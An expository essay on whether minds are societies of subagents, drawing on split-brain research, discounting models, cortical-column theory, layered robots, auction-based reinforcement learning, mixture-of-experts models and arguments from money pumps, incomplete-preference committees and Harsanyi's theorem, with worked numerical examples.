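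Researchers have not agreed on how many minds a split brain contains. De Haan and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient in 2020, and the matter is still under debate according to the programme of a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium whose speakers covered both Pinto's patients and the new group. Predicting these patients' behaviour is a narrower problem than explaining their consciousness, and an observer can generally do it well by assuming one set of goals and tracking separately what each hemisphere knows.

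### Planners, doers and competing interests

Most people have wanted one thing in advance and another when the time came. This looks more like a conflict of goals than anything in the split-brain experiments does. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled it as a conflict between a *planner*, who cares about a whole lifetime, and a series of *doers*, each of whom controls one period and cares only about it.

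Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has $300 to last three days, and her enjoyment on any day is the square root of the dollars she spends. The first day's doer spends everything, for an enjoyment of about 17, and leaves nothing for the other two days. The planner adds up the enjoyment from all three days, so it would prefer to spend $100 a day, for a total of 30. But the planner can't spend the money, just as Minsky's Work couldn't switch off Sleep. It can only make overspending feel bad, through something like guilt, or lock the money away. Thaler and Shefrin used this model to explain Christmas clubs, bank accounts that paid little or no interest and kept customers' savings from them until December. A unified agent would have no reason to accept both less interest and less access to its money.

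The psychiatrist George Ainslie needed no planner. He argued that people and animals discount future rewards *hyperbolically*, so that value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. In its usual form the rule is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Take k = 0.1 per day and a choice between $60 on a certain date and $100 ten days after it.

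| When the person considers the choice | Value of the $60 | Value of the $100 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the $60 is due | 60/4 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 | the $100 |
| 5 days before | 60/1.5 = 40 | 100/2.5 = 40 | neither |
| the day it is due | 60 | 100/2 = 50 | the $60 |

She plans to wait for the larger sum and changes her mind in the last five days, although she has learned nothing new. This cannot happen with *exponential* discounting, however impatient the person is, because each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor. With a factor of 0.93, on the day the $60 is available it is worth $60 to her and the $100 is worth about $48. Thirty days earlier they are worth about $6.80 and $5.50, so she would prefer the $60 both times.

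Ainslie describes the rewards as supporting competing *interests*, somewhat like bidders in a market. The interest in the $60 wins only when the money is close, so the interest in the $100 has to act beforehand, for example by getting a friend to hold the money. In 1974 he reported that some pigeons would peck a key whose only effect was to prevent a later offer of a small, early helping of food. Since pigeons are not thought to plan far ahead, this suggests that binding oneself in advance requires little ability to plan.

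He also thought that people could become more patient by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose the same offer comes every 30 days, and she assumes that today's decision also settles the next three. Four early payments are worth 60 + 15 + 8.6 + 6 = 89.6 today, and four late ones are worth 50 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 = 91.6. She now waits, though on today's choice alone she would have taken the $60. With only three choices in the bundle, the early payments would still be worth more, by about one point. The same calculation explains why "just this once" is a dangerous thought for someone on a diet, since it removes the later choices from the sum.

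A person who discounts this way is not a unified agent over time, because no single ranking fits both her plan and her later choice. But she need not contain two agents at any one moment, since one formula with one value of k produced the whole reversal. Thaler and Shefrin's doers and Ainslie's interests are useful names for what she wants at different times or distances, but we cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether separate mechanisms produce those wants.

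### One valuation system or two

Brain imaging seemed able to settle whether one mind is made of many agents. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from the same day to six weeks, and each person received one of the sums they chose.

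McClure's group used a simpler formula that produces the same kind of reversal. It counts a reward available now in full, and multiplies any later reward by a fixed penalty, β, and by a factor δ for each unit of delay. With β = 0.5 and δ close to 1, $60 today is worth 60, while $100 in ten days is worth about 50. If both sums are a month further off, the $60 is worth about 30 and the $100 is still worth about 50. The group proposed that β and δ reflect two systems in the brain, one impatient and the other patient.

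The scans fitted this. Several areas closely linked to the dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was money that day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active for every choice, whatever the delay. When people turned down immediate money, this second group was more active than the dopamine-linked areas. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water over delays of minutes.

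In the same year Kable and Glimcher, in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, reported results that don't fit two systems. Each person chose repeatedly between a fixed immediate sum and a later sum whose amount and delay varied. From these choices Kable and Glimcher worked out each person's discount rate, which stayed fairly stable from session to session in the ten people they selected for scanning, and used it to calculate how much each delayed offer was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with that value. All three regions belonged to McClure's supposedly impatient system. Because the immediate sum never changed, the changes in activity had to come from the delayed one.

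This also suggests another explanation of the 2004 scans. In the hyperbolic example above, $60 today is worth 60 but $60 in a month is worth 15. An area that tracked value would therefore be more active whenever an option was available that day, even if it didn't respond specifically to immediacy. The later experiment counts quite heavily against an impatient subagent located in those areas, but it doesn't exclude every kind of division. Several processes could contribute to a single measure of value, and the side areas of the prefrontal cortex might still affect which option a person takes. That would be a division of labour in which parts can influence a choice without having preferences of their own.

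### Columns that vote

The theory closest in spirit to Minsky's is Jeff Hawkins's proposal that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of many copies of one capable unit. It builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's idea that this unit, a small patch of cortex called a cortical column, is the basis of mammalian intelligence. In Hawkins's *Thousand Brains* theory, each column learns models of whole objects by tracking movement, even though it receives information from only a small patch of skin or retina. As a fingertip moves over a mug, a column records on a kind of internal map what the finger feels at each place. Many columns model the same mug at once and reach agreement by voting.

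A column is much more capable than Grasp or Find, because it can recognise an object on its own. All columns do roughly the same job. Minsky expected agencies to have private internal languages, but *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a computer system, based on the column theory, whose units exchange messages in a common format.

That system is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative tests of it. Monty's version of a column is a *learning module*, which receives information from a small patch of a simulated camera image. The module keeps a list of hypotheses about which object it is sensing, how the object is turned and where on it the sensor is, and gives each hypothesis a score for the evidence so far. After every movement, the module works out where the sensor should now be under each hypothesis,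 and compares what the sensor detects with its model of that place. A mismatch in shape lowers the score, but a mismatch in colour doesn't, because the designers wanted Monty to rely mainly on shape.

Monty learned 77 household objects from 14 angles each, with labels giving the correct name and orientation. It then had to recognise them one at a time:

| Test condition | Objects recognised |
|---|---|
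| Angles it had learned | 98.6% |
| Learned angles, with noise in what it sensed | 95.1% |
| New angles | 93.0% |
| New angles and noise | 88.1% |
| New angles and noise, with every object the same blue | 73.1% |

The last figure is impressive because a soup can is hard to tell from another can of similar size without the labels. But the researchers, who belong to the project that built Monty, did all of this in simulation, with single objects and no clutter.

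A single module can do the whole task, and voting mainly makes it faster. Suppose one module senses a curved rim, which could belong to a mug, a cup or a bowl, and a second senses a thin loop a few centimetres away. For each possible object, the first module calculates where the second would be and sends the results as votes. Only the mug has a loop in the right place, so "mug" gains support. The modules' positions have to fit as well as the object's name. Leadholm and colleagues found that adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps Monty needed, while accuracy stayed about the same. Some of this gain may come from the stopping rule rather than from voting, because Monty stopped once any two modules were confident, which is easier to reach with more modules.

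These tests show that a system of this design can work, but they are not evidence that the cortex uses it. Leadholm and colleagues did not aim for biological realism in the details.

A learning module in Monty fits the definition of a subagent much better than Grasp does, because the movements it proposes are easy to predict from what it "believes" and what it is trying to find out. It can work out which place on an object would best separate its two leading hypotheses, such as the end that distinguishes a fork from a spoon, and propose moving the sensor there. If several modules propose different movements, the motor system takes the proposal with the highest confidence, much as Selfridge's decision demon picks the loudest shriek.

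Yet the whole system does not seem divided. All the modules have the same task of identifying the object, so they can differ only in their estimates, and sharing evidence brings those closer together. This kind of voting would not resolve the conflict between Builder and Wrecker, which could have the same estimate of every block's position and still have opposite goals for the blocks.

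## Robots and learning programs built from many simple agents

Voting of Monty's kind cannot decide which of two behaviours should control a robot's wheels. Engineers who built machines from many simple agents had to implement a way to make that choice in hardware and code. Those who also wanted the agents to learn faced the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which parts of a system were responsible for a success or failure.

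### Brooks's layered robots

In the mid-1980s most designers divided a mobile robot's control program into stages. One stage built a model of the world from sensor data, another used the model to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Rodney Brooks, who worked in the same MIT laboratory as Minsky, pointed out in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) that such a robot can't run until every stage exists. He divided the program by behaviour instead, in a design he called the *subsumption architecture*. Each layer links sensors to motors for one kind of activity, and the lowest layer is a complete control system that engineers can test and then leave alone.

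The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything. Sonar sensors produce a rough map of nearby obstacles, and a module called Feelforce treats each obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. If the combined push is large, a module called Runaway sends a command to turn and move away. Another module, Collide, sends a halt signal whenever something is straight ahead. Collide does not detect whether the robot is moving, so many of its signals have no effect.

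The second layer makes the robot wander by choosing a new direction every ten seconds or so. Its Avoid module combines this direction with the push from the obstacles, which bends the robot's path around them. The third layer makes the robot explore by looking for a corridor of free space and steering along it.

A higher layer takes control through *suppression*. A wire from the higher layer ends at the input of a lower module, and any signal on that wire replaces the module's usual input for a fixed time. For example, a heading from Avoid replaces Runaway's command on its way to the motors. Runaway keeps producing commands, and they get through again when the time is up, unless Avoid sends another heading. A failure in a higher layer therefore leaves the robot less capable but still able to avoid obstacles. A related device, *inhibition*, blocks a module's output without replacing it.

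Brooks ran the system in simulation and on a robot about 17 inches across. With only the lowest layer, the robot found an open space and stayed there until someone approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. It hit nothing in several hours, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. With the third layer, it usually headed for the far end of the room and detoured around people who walked in front of it. The planned stereo vision wasn't ready, so a simpler sonar program found the corridors.

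Faulty sonar readings sometimes gave the robot a goal on the other side of a wall. The robot then stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly balanced. After a few seconds, a module that checked only whether the robot was idle started a search for a new corridor. The robot recovered even though no part of it had detected that the goal was impossible.

The modules in Brooks's subsumption robots are simple agents in Minsky's sense. None needed more than sixteen internal states, they shared no memory, and messages between them often got lost. Brooks described them as "agents each busy with their own solipsist world". But he settled conflicts between them more crudely than Minsky did. Under Minsky's principle of non-compromise, two agents that block each other both lose influence, while in a subsumption robot the engineer decides in advance which signal will replace which.

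Some later robots learned part of this coordination. Brooks and Pattie Maes reported in 1990 that Genghis, a six-legged robot, had learned to walk. Switches on its belly signalled a fall, and a trailing wheel measured forward movement. Each leg behaviour tracked how these signals correlated with its own activity and gradually became active at more useful times. The signals came quickly, so it was fairly easy to tell which behaviours had helped. This is much harder when the reward comes many steps after the action that earned it.

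### Where subsumption stalled

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls the early subsumption robots speeding around the laboratory while robots of the older kind were still planning. The most ambitious, Herbert, searched an office for drink cans and collected them. Gat found no record that Herbert ever completed the whole task without a mistake, and wrote that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

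He suggests that subsumption had a "capability ceiling" because it offered no good way to manage complexity, and quotes a critique that Hartley published in 1991. A higher layer works by interfering with signals inside a lower one, so the engineer cannot design the two separately. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes artificial, and that a low-level behaviour sometimes should override a higher one. For instance, a robot exploring a corridor should stop at the top of a staircase, even if the far end looks promising.

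Brooks proposed reducing the direct links between behaviours and letting them "communicate through the world", so that one behaviour would respond to what another had physically done. Hartley found that this rarely worked, because similar situations can call for different actions. For example, a robot holding a can at a doorway may have just picked the can up or may be about to deliver it.

It would often help a robot to remember what happened a moment ago. Gat describes a robot approaching a wall at an angle that makes its sonar pulse bounce away from the sensor. The wall seems to vanish, and a robot that responds only to its current readings may drive into it. Around 1990, several groups dealt with such problems by dividing the controller into three parts. One part responds to the sensors and stores almost nothing, another selects among these responses using a record of what has happened,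 and a slow planner makes predictions. At least one version used subsumption for the middle part.

Gat designed one of the three-part systems, so he was not a neutral judge. He contrasts Herbert with small robots that were much more reliable, but he concedes that Herbert's task was harder. Still, the history is reasonable evidence that many simple agents can move a robot around safely without a central model of the world, and that longer tasks need memory and a part that keeps track of the task. That part need not be a homunculus, since it can follow stored instructions about which behaviour to run next.

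### Maes's behaviour network

In the subsumption architecture, an engineer fixes the priorities when connecting the wires. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, described a network in which priorities arise while the robot is running. She called its units *competence modules* and compared them to Minsky's mindless agents. Singh says that Minsky's book directly inspired Maes's system.

Each module does one thing, such as picking up a board. It has lists of the conditions that must hold before it can run, the facts its action should make true, and the facts its action should make false. Picking up a board requires an empty hand and a board within reach. Afterwards the board is in the hand, and the hand is no longer empty.

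Every module also has an activation level. The situation raises the level of modules whose conditions it satisfies, and goals raise the level of modules that could achieve them. A module that can't run yet raises the activation of those that could supply its missing conditions, and a module that can run raises the activation of those that its action would help. Each module lowers the activation of any other that would undo one of its conditions, and achieved goals lower the activation of modules that would reverse them. At each step, the network runs the most active module that has all its conditions satisfied and a level above a threshold. That module's activation then falls to zero.

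In a small invented example, a robot's goal is a sanded board, and it can pick up either the board or a paint sprayer. The goal adds 40 points a step to the module Sand, and the situation adds 10 points to Pick-up-board and 15 to Pick-up-sprayer. Sand can't run without a board in the hand, so from the second step onwards it sends half of its level from the previous step to Pick-up-board. The example leaves out the other links and the decay that keeps levels from growing without limit.

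| Step | Sand | Pick-up-board | Pick-up-sprayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (can't run) | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 80 (can't run) | 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 | 30 |

With a threshold of 35, the robot picks up the board at step 2, and Sand can run at the next step. With a threshold of 12, it would have grabbed the sprayer at step 1, before any activation from the goal had reached Pick-up-board. A higher threshold slows the robot but gives activation from more distant goals time to reach the modules that can act now. The network therefore does a little planning without producing an explicit plan.

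The threshold is one of five numbers that affect the whole network. The others set how strongly it responds to goals, the situation, conflicts between goals and its own recent activity. Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, admits that good values were sometimes very difficult to find by hand. Her remedy was a second network of the same kind, whose actions would adjust the first network's numbers based on its observed performance. This resembles Minsky's B-brain, except that the second network had explicit performance goals.

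A more serious weakness is that the network has no variables. It needs separate modules for picking up a board and picking up a sprayer, so a robot that handles a hundred objects would need a hundred modules just to pick them up. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* proposes an extension, based on Minsky's pronomes, that lets one module act on whatever currently fills a role.

Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, tested the network in a detailed simulation of the choices facing a wild animal. He found several deficiencies and traced them to how the mechanism computes its choices. He calls the test "rather severe", and the network might do better on a robot with fewer goals. But a severe test is relevant here because Minsky proposed his society as an account of minds with a great many competing concerns.

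*Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes Brooks and Maes as both working from the premise that a truly reactive system keeps every part of its intelligence active and sampling the environment all the time. This helps a robot respond to surprises, but it doesn't determine which part deserves credit when a long series of actions succeeds.

### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

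Suppose a program makes ten moves and receives a reward only at the end. John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computing, designed the *bucket brigade* algorithm, described in a 1985 paper, to pass credit back to the earlier moves. Its agents are if-then rules that bid for the chance to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it and receives the bid of the rule that acts next. The last rule to act receives the reward.

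Take three rules, A, B and C, that always act in that order. Each starts with 100 points and bids a tenth of what it has, and C earns a reward of 50. (The numbers are invented.)

| After trial | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

C pays 10 in the first trial and receives 50. It bids 14 in the second trial because it is richer, so B makes a profit, and in the third trial B's higher bid begins to benefit A. Credit for the reward moves back one rule per trial, and each rule needs information only about its own payments. If the same sequence keeps repeating, all three eventually bid 50, the full value of the reward.

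Eric Baum turned this scheme into a more complete economy. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he introduced the *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its agents auction control of the whole task to one another. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that arrives and sells control to the next winner. An agent that buys control of a half-built tower for 20 points, adds a correct block and sells for 25 earns 5. If it adds the wrong block, later agents will probably offer less, and repeated losses will bankrupt it. The system removes bankrupt agents and introduces new ones, so the population can improve.

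Baum insisted on conserving money in these transactions, because otherwise agents could grow rich on payments that no reward backed. He also insisted on clear ownership, without which an agent could collect part of a reward that others had earned.

Baum's main test was a simulated version of the task Minsky and Papert had given their robot. The program had to copy a target stack of coloured blocks, using a hand that moved one block at a time. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem-Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that an economy starting from random computer code learned to solve almost all random problems with target stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks. A similar economy learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

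The stacking result is strong evidence that simple agents can learn long sequences when payments pass credit back between them. But the task was less varied than the height of 200 suggests, because a program that can reliably find and place the next block can repeat the procedure for a stack of any height. The simulation also left out seeing and grasping real blocks, which the robot at MIT had to do.

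### Auctions that reward honest bids

None of these systems came with a proof that agents working for their own profit would produce the best behaviour for the group. This is hard to prove because each agent's best bid depends on how the others bid. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), which opens with a quotation from Minsky, dealt with this problem by changing the auction.

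Each agent in their system has one fixed action and a small neural network that decides how much to bid for the right to perform it. The highest bidder acts but pays only the second-highest bid. Economists call this a Vickrey auction. The winner's payoff is

payoff = r + γb − p,

where r is the immediate reward, b is the highest bid in the next auction and p is the price the winner pays now. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agents that lose an auction receive nothing and pay nothing.

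In an invented two-step task, a robot is building a tower, and the last block is behind a box. An agent called Find can locate the block for no immediate reward, and Put can then place it on the tower for 10 points. At either step, Kick can knock the tower over for 3 points, which ends the task. Kick's action is therefore worth 3 at both steps. Put's action is worth 10 once the robot has found the block. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, Find's action is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start, because it makes Put's reward possible. If every agent bids what its action is worth, Find wins the first auction and Put wins the second.

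In an auction where winners pay their own bids, Put would have a reason to offer just over 3, enough to beat Kick. Find would then receive only about 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for locating the block. Kick could outbid Find at the start, and the group would earn 3 points instead of 10.

The second-price rule removes Put's reason to bid low. Against Kick's bid of 3, Put pays 3 whether it bids 4 or 10, so a low bid saves nothing and might lose the auction to an unexpected rival. A bid above 10 would change the result only if a rival had also bid more than 10, and Put would then pay more than the opportunity is worth. In the last auction, Put therefore does best to bid its true value, whatever the others do. Find can expect an honest bid of 10 in that auction, so its own honest bid is 9. The same reasoning applies backwards through a task of any fixed length.

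In reinforcement learning, an action's *Q-value* is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action now and making the best choices afterwards. If every agent bids the Q-value of its action, the highest bidder in each auction is always the agent whose action is best for the group.

Overbidding remains a problem. Put could bid 100 and still pay only 3, but Find would treat the block's location as worth 90. Chang and colleagues call such inflated values *market bubbles*. They give every agent a clone with the same action. Honest clones bid the same amount, so the winner pays exactly what it bid.

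| Auction | Honest bids | Winner receives | Winner pays | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Find 9, its clone 9, Kick 3, its clone 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 0 |
| After finding the block | Put 10, its clone 10, Kick 3, its clone 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Competition between clones removes all the profit, as it would between identical firms in an economics textbook.

If each agent already knew its Q-value, honest bidding would be best for it whatever the others did. But when the Q-value depends on later bids, Chang and colleagues prove only that honest bidding is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others stay honest. Other equilibria can exist. For example, Put could bid 100 against a clone bidding 10, and neither could gain by changing its bid. In tasks of fixed length, honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding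 bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Chang and colleagues leave open whether learning agents will reach that equilibrium.

### What the auction experiments found

Chang and colleagues first used a one-step task with four possible actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Agents in the cloned second-price auction learned bids closest to these values and made the best choices as a group. In a longer task, the group had to move along a line of positions to a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Every version without clones failed to learn the best route. When winners paid their own bids and had no clones, the bids fell almost to zero, as expected from the theory. Some second-price versions developed bubbles, in which the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. The most efficient version had clones and paid the previous winner the second-highest bid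 instead of the highest. With that change, Put's bid of 100 would not have misled Find if Put's clone had bid 10.

A harder test used two rooms joined by a door. The agents controlled three skills the system had already learned: opening the door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. At first only the green goal earned a reward, then the experimenters moved the reward to the blue one. The society adapted much faster than a single learner choosing among the same three skills, and fewer of its connection weights changed, by smaller amounts. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewarding each agent locally lets one agent learn without disturbing the others, though they call the analysis incomplete.

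In another test, the agents chose among six rotations and shifts to straighten images of handwritten digits so that a ready-made program could recognise them. The agents averaged 0.933 out of a possible 1. All these tasks were small, and each result came from only three or five runs.

Another weakness of the two-room test is that the single learner and the society learned by different methods. The single learner adjusted its choices directly, using a method called policy gradient, while the society's bids were in effect estimates of each action's value. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, published in 2021 by four of the same researchers, proved that some ordinary methods of learning action values can also keep the feedback for different decisions separate in tasks without loops, while policy-gradient methods cannot. The society's faster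 adaptation may therefore have come largely from learning values, which doesn't require a market.

Recent work has mostly applied the economic idea to much larger agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers using auctions to divide resources among AI agents that act for different people. These agents are whole systems that serve users, so the proposal is closer to designing a market for people than to explaining how one mind works. The paper also doesn't test whether a capable system could grow from agents as simple as Find and Put.

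Chang's bidders are still closer to subagents than Brooks's modules are. Each bidder learns to increase its own payoff, and an observer who knows what it has learned to expect can predict its bids fairly well. When all the bidders are honest, the group makes the same choices as a single ideal learner, so the whole can act as one agent even though each part seeks its own profit.

### The "experts" inside language models

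Many current language models contain components called experts, which might suggest a society of specialists. The design goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), in which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks together with a *gating network* that learned how much weight to give each one for each input. The small networks came to handle different kinds of input, which reduced interference between them during training.

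In a modern language model, an expert is a block of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains several such blocks and a small *router*. For every word or piece of a word, the router calculates a score for each expert and sends the current list of numbers to the few with the highest scores. If experts 2 and 5 receive weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is

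output = 0.7 × E₂(x) + 0.3 × E₅(x),

where x is the list of numbers arriving at the layer and E₂(x) is what expert 2 calculates from it. The other experts do nothing for that word. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters without using all of them each time. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each word or piece of a word.

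*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), by Albert Jiang and colleagues at the company Mistral AI, describes a model with 8 experts in each of 32 layers, or 256 in all. Two experts work on each piece of text in every layer, so each piece passes through 64. The researchers checked whether the experts specialised by subject and found no obvious pattern. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. The choice of experts seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code. Researchers did find experts that specialised in particular subjects and vocabulary in another model, OLMoE.

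Even an expert block used only for biology would not be a goal-directed agent. It applies the same calculation whenever the router selects it, and that calculation completely explains its output. Supposing that the block has beliefs about biology or wants to answer well doesn't make its output easier to predict. It also has no reward of its own in training, because one error signal for the whole model adjusts the experts and the router together, whereas each of Chang's agents learns from its own profit or loss. Experts don't bid for work either, since the router calculates the scores, and engineers often add a training penalty to spread the work evenly across the hardware.

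The experts in a mixture-of-experts language model are simple agents in Minsky's sense, like the attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model could still contain subagents, but we have no reason to expect their boundaries to match the blocks that engineers named experts. A lasting goal would have to affect many successive words, and the model may use different experts for each word.

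## When a group of subagents behaves like a single agent

Chang's honest bidders can act as one agent, but they all earn the same kind of points. Subagents that want different outcomes may not act as one agent, and the group might then lose things that all of them value. Economists and AI researchers have mostly studied this by asking which trades a group would accept and whether someone could exploit the group through them.

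### Money pumps

Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she has A, she will pay a dollar to swap it for C, another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has what she started with and is three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

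A careful person might see where the trades were leading and refuse the first one. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter standard. The victim must end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

Many writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict that a very capable AI would come to act as if it were maximising a utility function, because it would not keep losing things it valued. By the same reasoning, if disagreement among a mind's subagents made the mind easy to exploit, whatever improved the mind would also tend to turn it into a unified agent.

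### A committee with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that a group can avoid exploitation without becoming a unified agent. His model is a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. Take two members and three outcomes, where A+ is a slightly better version of A:

| Outcome | Value to member 1 | Value to member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
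| A+ | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |

If the committee has A and someone offers A+, both members gain and it accepts. It refuses to swap A or A+ for B, because member 2 would lose. It also refuses to swap B for A or A+, because member 1 would lose. (Wentworth's rule requires only that no member loses, while a stricter rule would require every member to gain. They agree here because neither member values two outcomes equally.)

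Nobody can pump money out of this committee. Every trade it accepts makes both members better off, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it began with less. Yet it has no utility function. A utility function would have to give equal numbers to any two outcomes the committee won't trade in either direction, so A would equal B and B would equal A+, but the committee prefers A+ to A. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent.

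Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of outcomes, provided those preferences aren't circular. It doesn't follow that real minds contain subagents. Someone who cannot decide between law and music, but would prefer higher pay in either career, chooses like a committee with one member for each career. Those members may be only a convenient way to describe her preferences.

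Committees can also describe systems whose preferences depend on their history. If the price of oil rises and then falls back, traders who sold at the top are richer, and the market may have different preferences at the same prices. Wentworth treats the distribution of wealth as a hidden part of the market's state. The traders will never agree to undo a change in that distribution, because at least one of them would lose wealth.

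He suggests that people, too, choose approximately like committees of utility-maximising subagents. His model explains quite well why people stick with what they have, but it is less good at explaining temptation. The person in Ainslie's example plans to wait for $100, then takes $60 as the date approaches. On a committee whose members have vetoes, the member who wanted the $100 would have blocked that change. The model also differs from Minsky's principle of non-compromise, under which two agencies that kept blocking each other would both lose control.

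### Why the members would sign a contract

Wentworth later changed his mind and credited Nate Soares, another AI researcher, with persuading him. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) gives a version of their conversation, which followed a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) states the argument most fully, using the example of two friends sharing a pizza, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as A+ and anchovy as B.

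The committee can't be exploited, but it misses opportunities. Suppose chance will put it in one of two situations. Either it has A and someone offers B, or it has B and someone offers A+. It would refuse both offers. If the situations are equally likely, the members can do better by agreeing beforehand to accept whichever offer comes:

| Situation | Change for member 1 | Change for member 2 |
|---|---|---|
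| Has A, accepts B | +2 | −1 |
| Has B, accepts A+ | −1 | +2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Each member gives up a veto and expects to gain half a point. The committee now ranks A+ above B and B above A, so it has become a unified agent.

If the first situation has a chance of 0.8, member 1 gains an average of 1.4 from the same contract and member 2 loses an average of 0.4, so member 2 won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is for the members to draw lots when they sign, so that member 2 has only a one in four chance of giving up its veto on swapping A for B. Member 1 still gives up its veto on swapping B for A+. The committee moves into B with a chance of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and out of it with a chance of 0.2, so B is as likely as before. The only overall change is that a 0.2 chance of A becomes a 0.2 chance of A+, and each member gains an average of 0.2. The committee has a utility function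 whichever way the draw goes, because even if member 2 keeps its veto, the function can assign A and B the same number and A+ a higher one.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever a system prefers one outcome to another and has no preference between a third outcome and either of them. They call the argument informal and list several weaknesses. The members must agree about how likely each offer is. They must also settle on one contract, though many may benefit everyone while dividing the gains differently. And the members plan ahead when they sign but consider only the next outcome when they trade, which is oddly inconsistent. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the planning may come from outside the system, from a designer, evolution or the process that trains a neural network.

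### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding the members' values gives the completed ranking. A is worth 0 + 1 = 1, B is worth 2 + 0 = 2, and A+ is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

John Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that all of them use the same probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. The group's value for a gamble can then depend only on each member's expected utility. The group must also value an even chance of two prizes exactly halfway between its values for the prizes themselves. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities meets both conditions. A further condition, that the group prefers whatever every member prefers,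 rules out negative weights.

Harsanyi took it for granted that the group is a unified agent and worked out what it must look like. Wentworth and Lorell's contract is an attempt to supply the missing step, a reason for the members to form such a group in the first place. Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open, and they can change the ranking completely:

| Weights (member 1, member 2) | A | B | A+ | Group's favourite |
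|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A+ |
| 4, 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | B |
| 1, 4 | 4 | 2 | 9 | A+ |

With weights of 4 and 1, the group has member 1's ranking, and with 1 and 4 it has member 2's. Even the effect of equal weights depends on the scale of each member's values. Doubling all of member 1's values would not change any choice member 1 makes, but it would change the unweighted sums to 1 for A, 4 for B and 4 for A+. The members therefore need a common scale, or a bargain that settles the weights without one.

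### When the members hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's result depends on shared probabilities. Suppose the committee must choose between two bets on tomorrow's weather. The first gives it B if it rains and A+ if it stays dry, and the second swaps these outcomes. Member 1 thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and member 2 thinks it is 0.1.

| | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 |
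| Member 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 |

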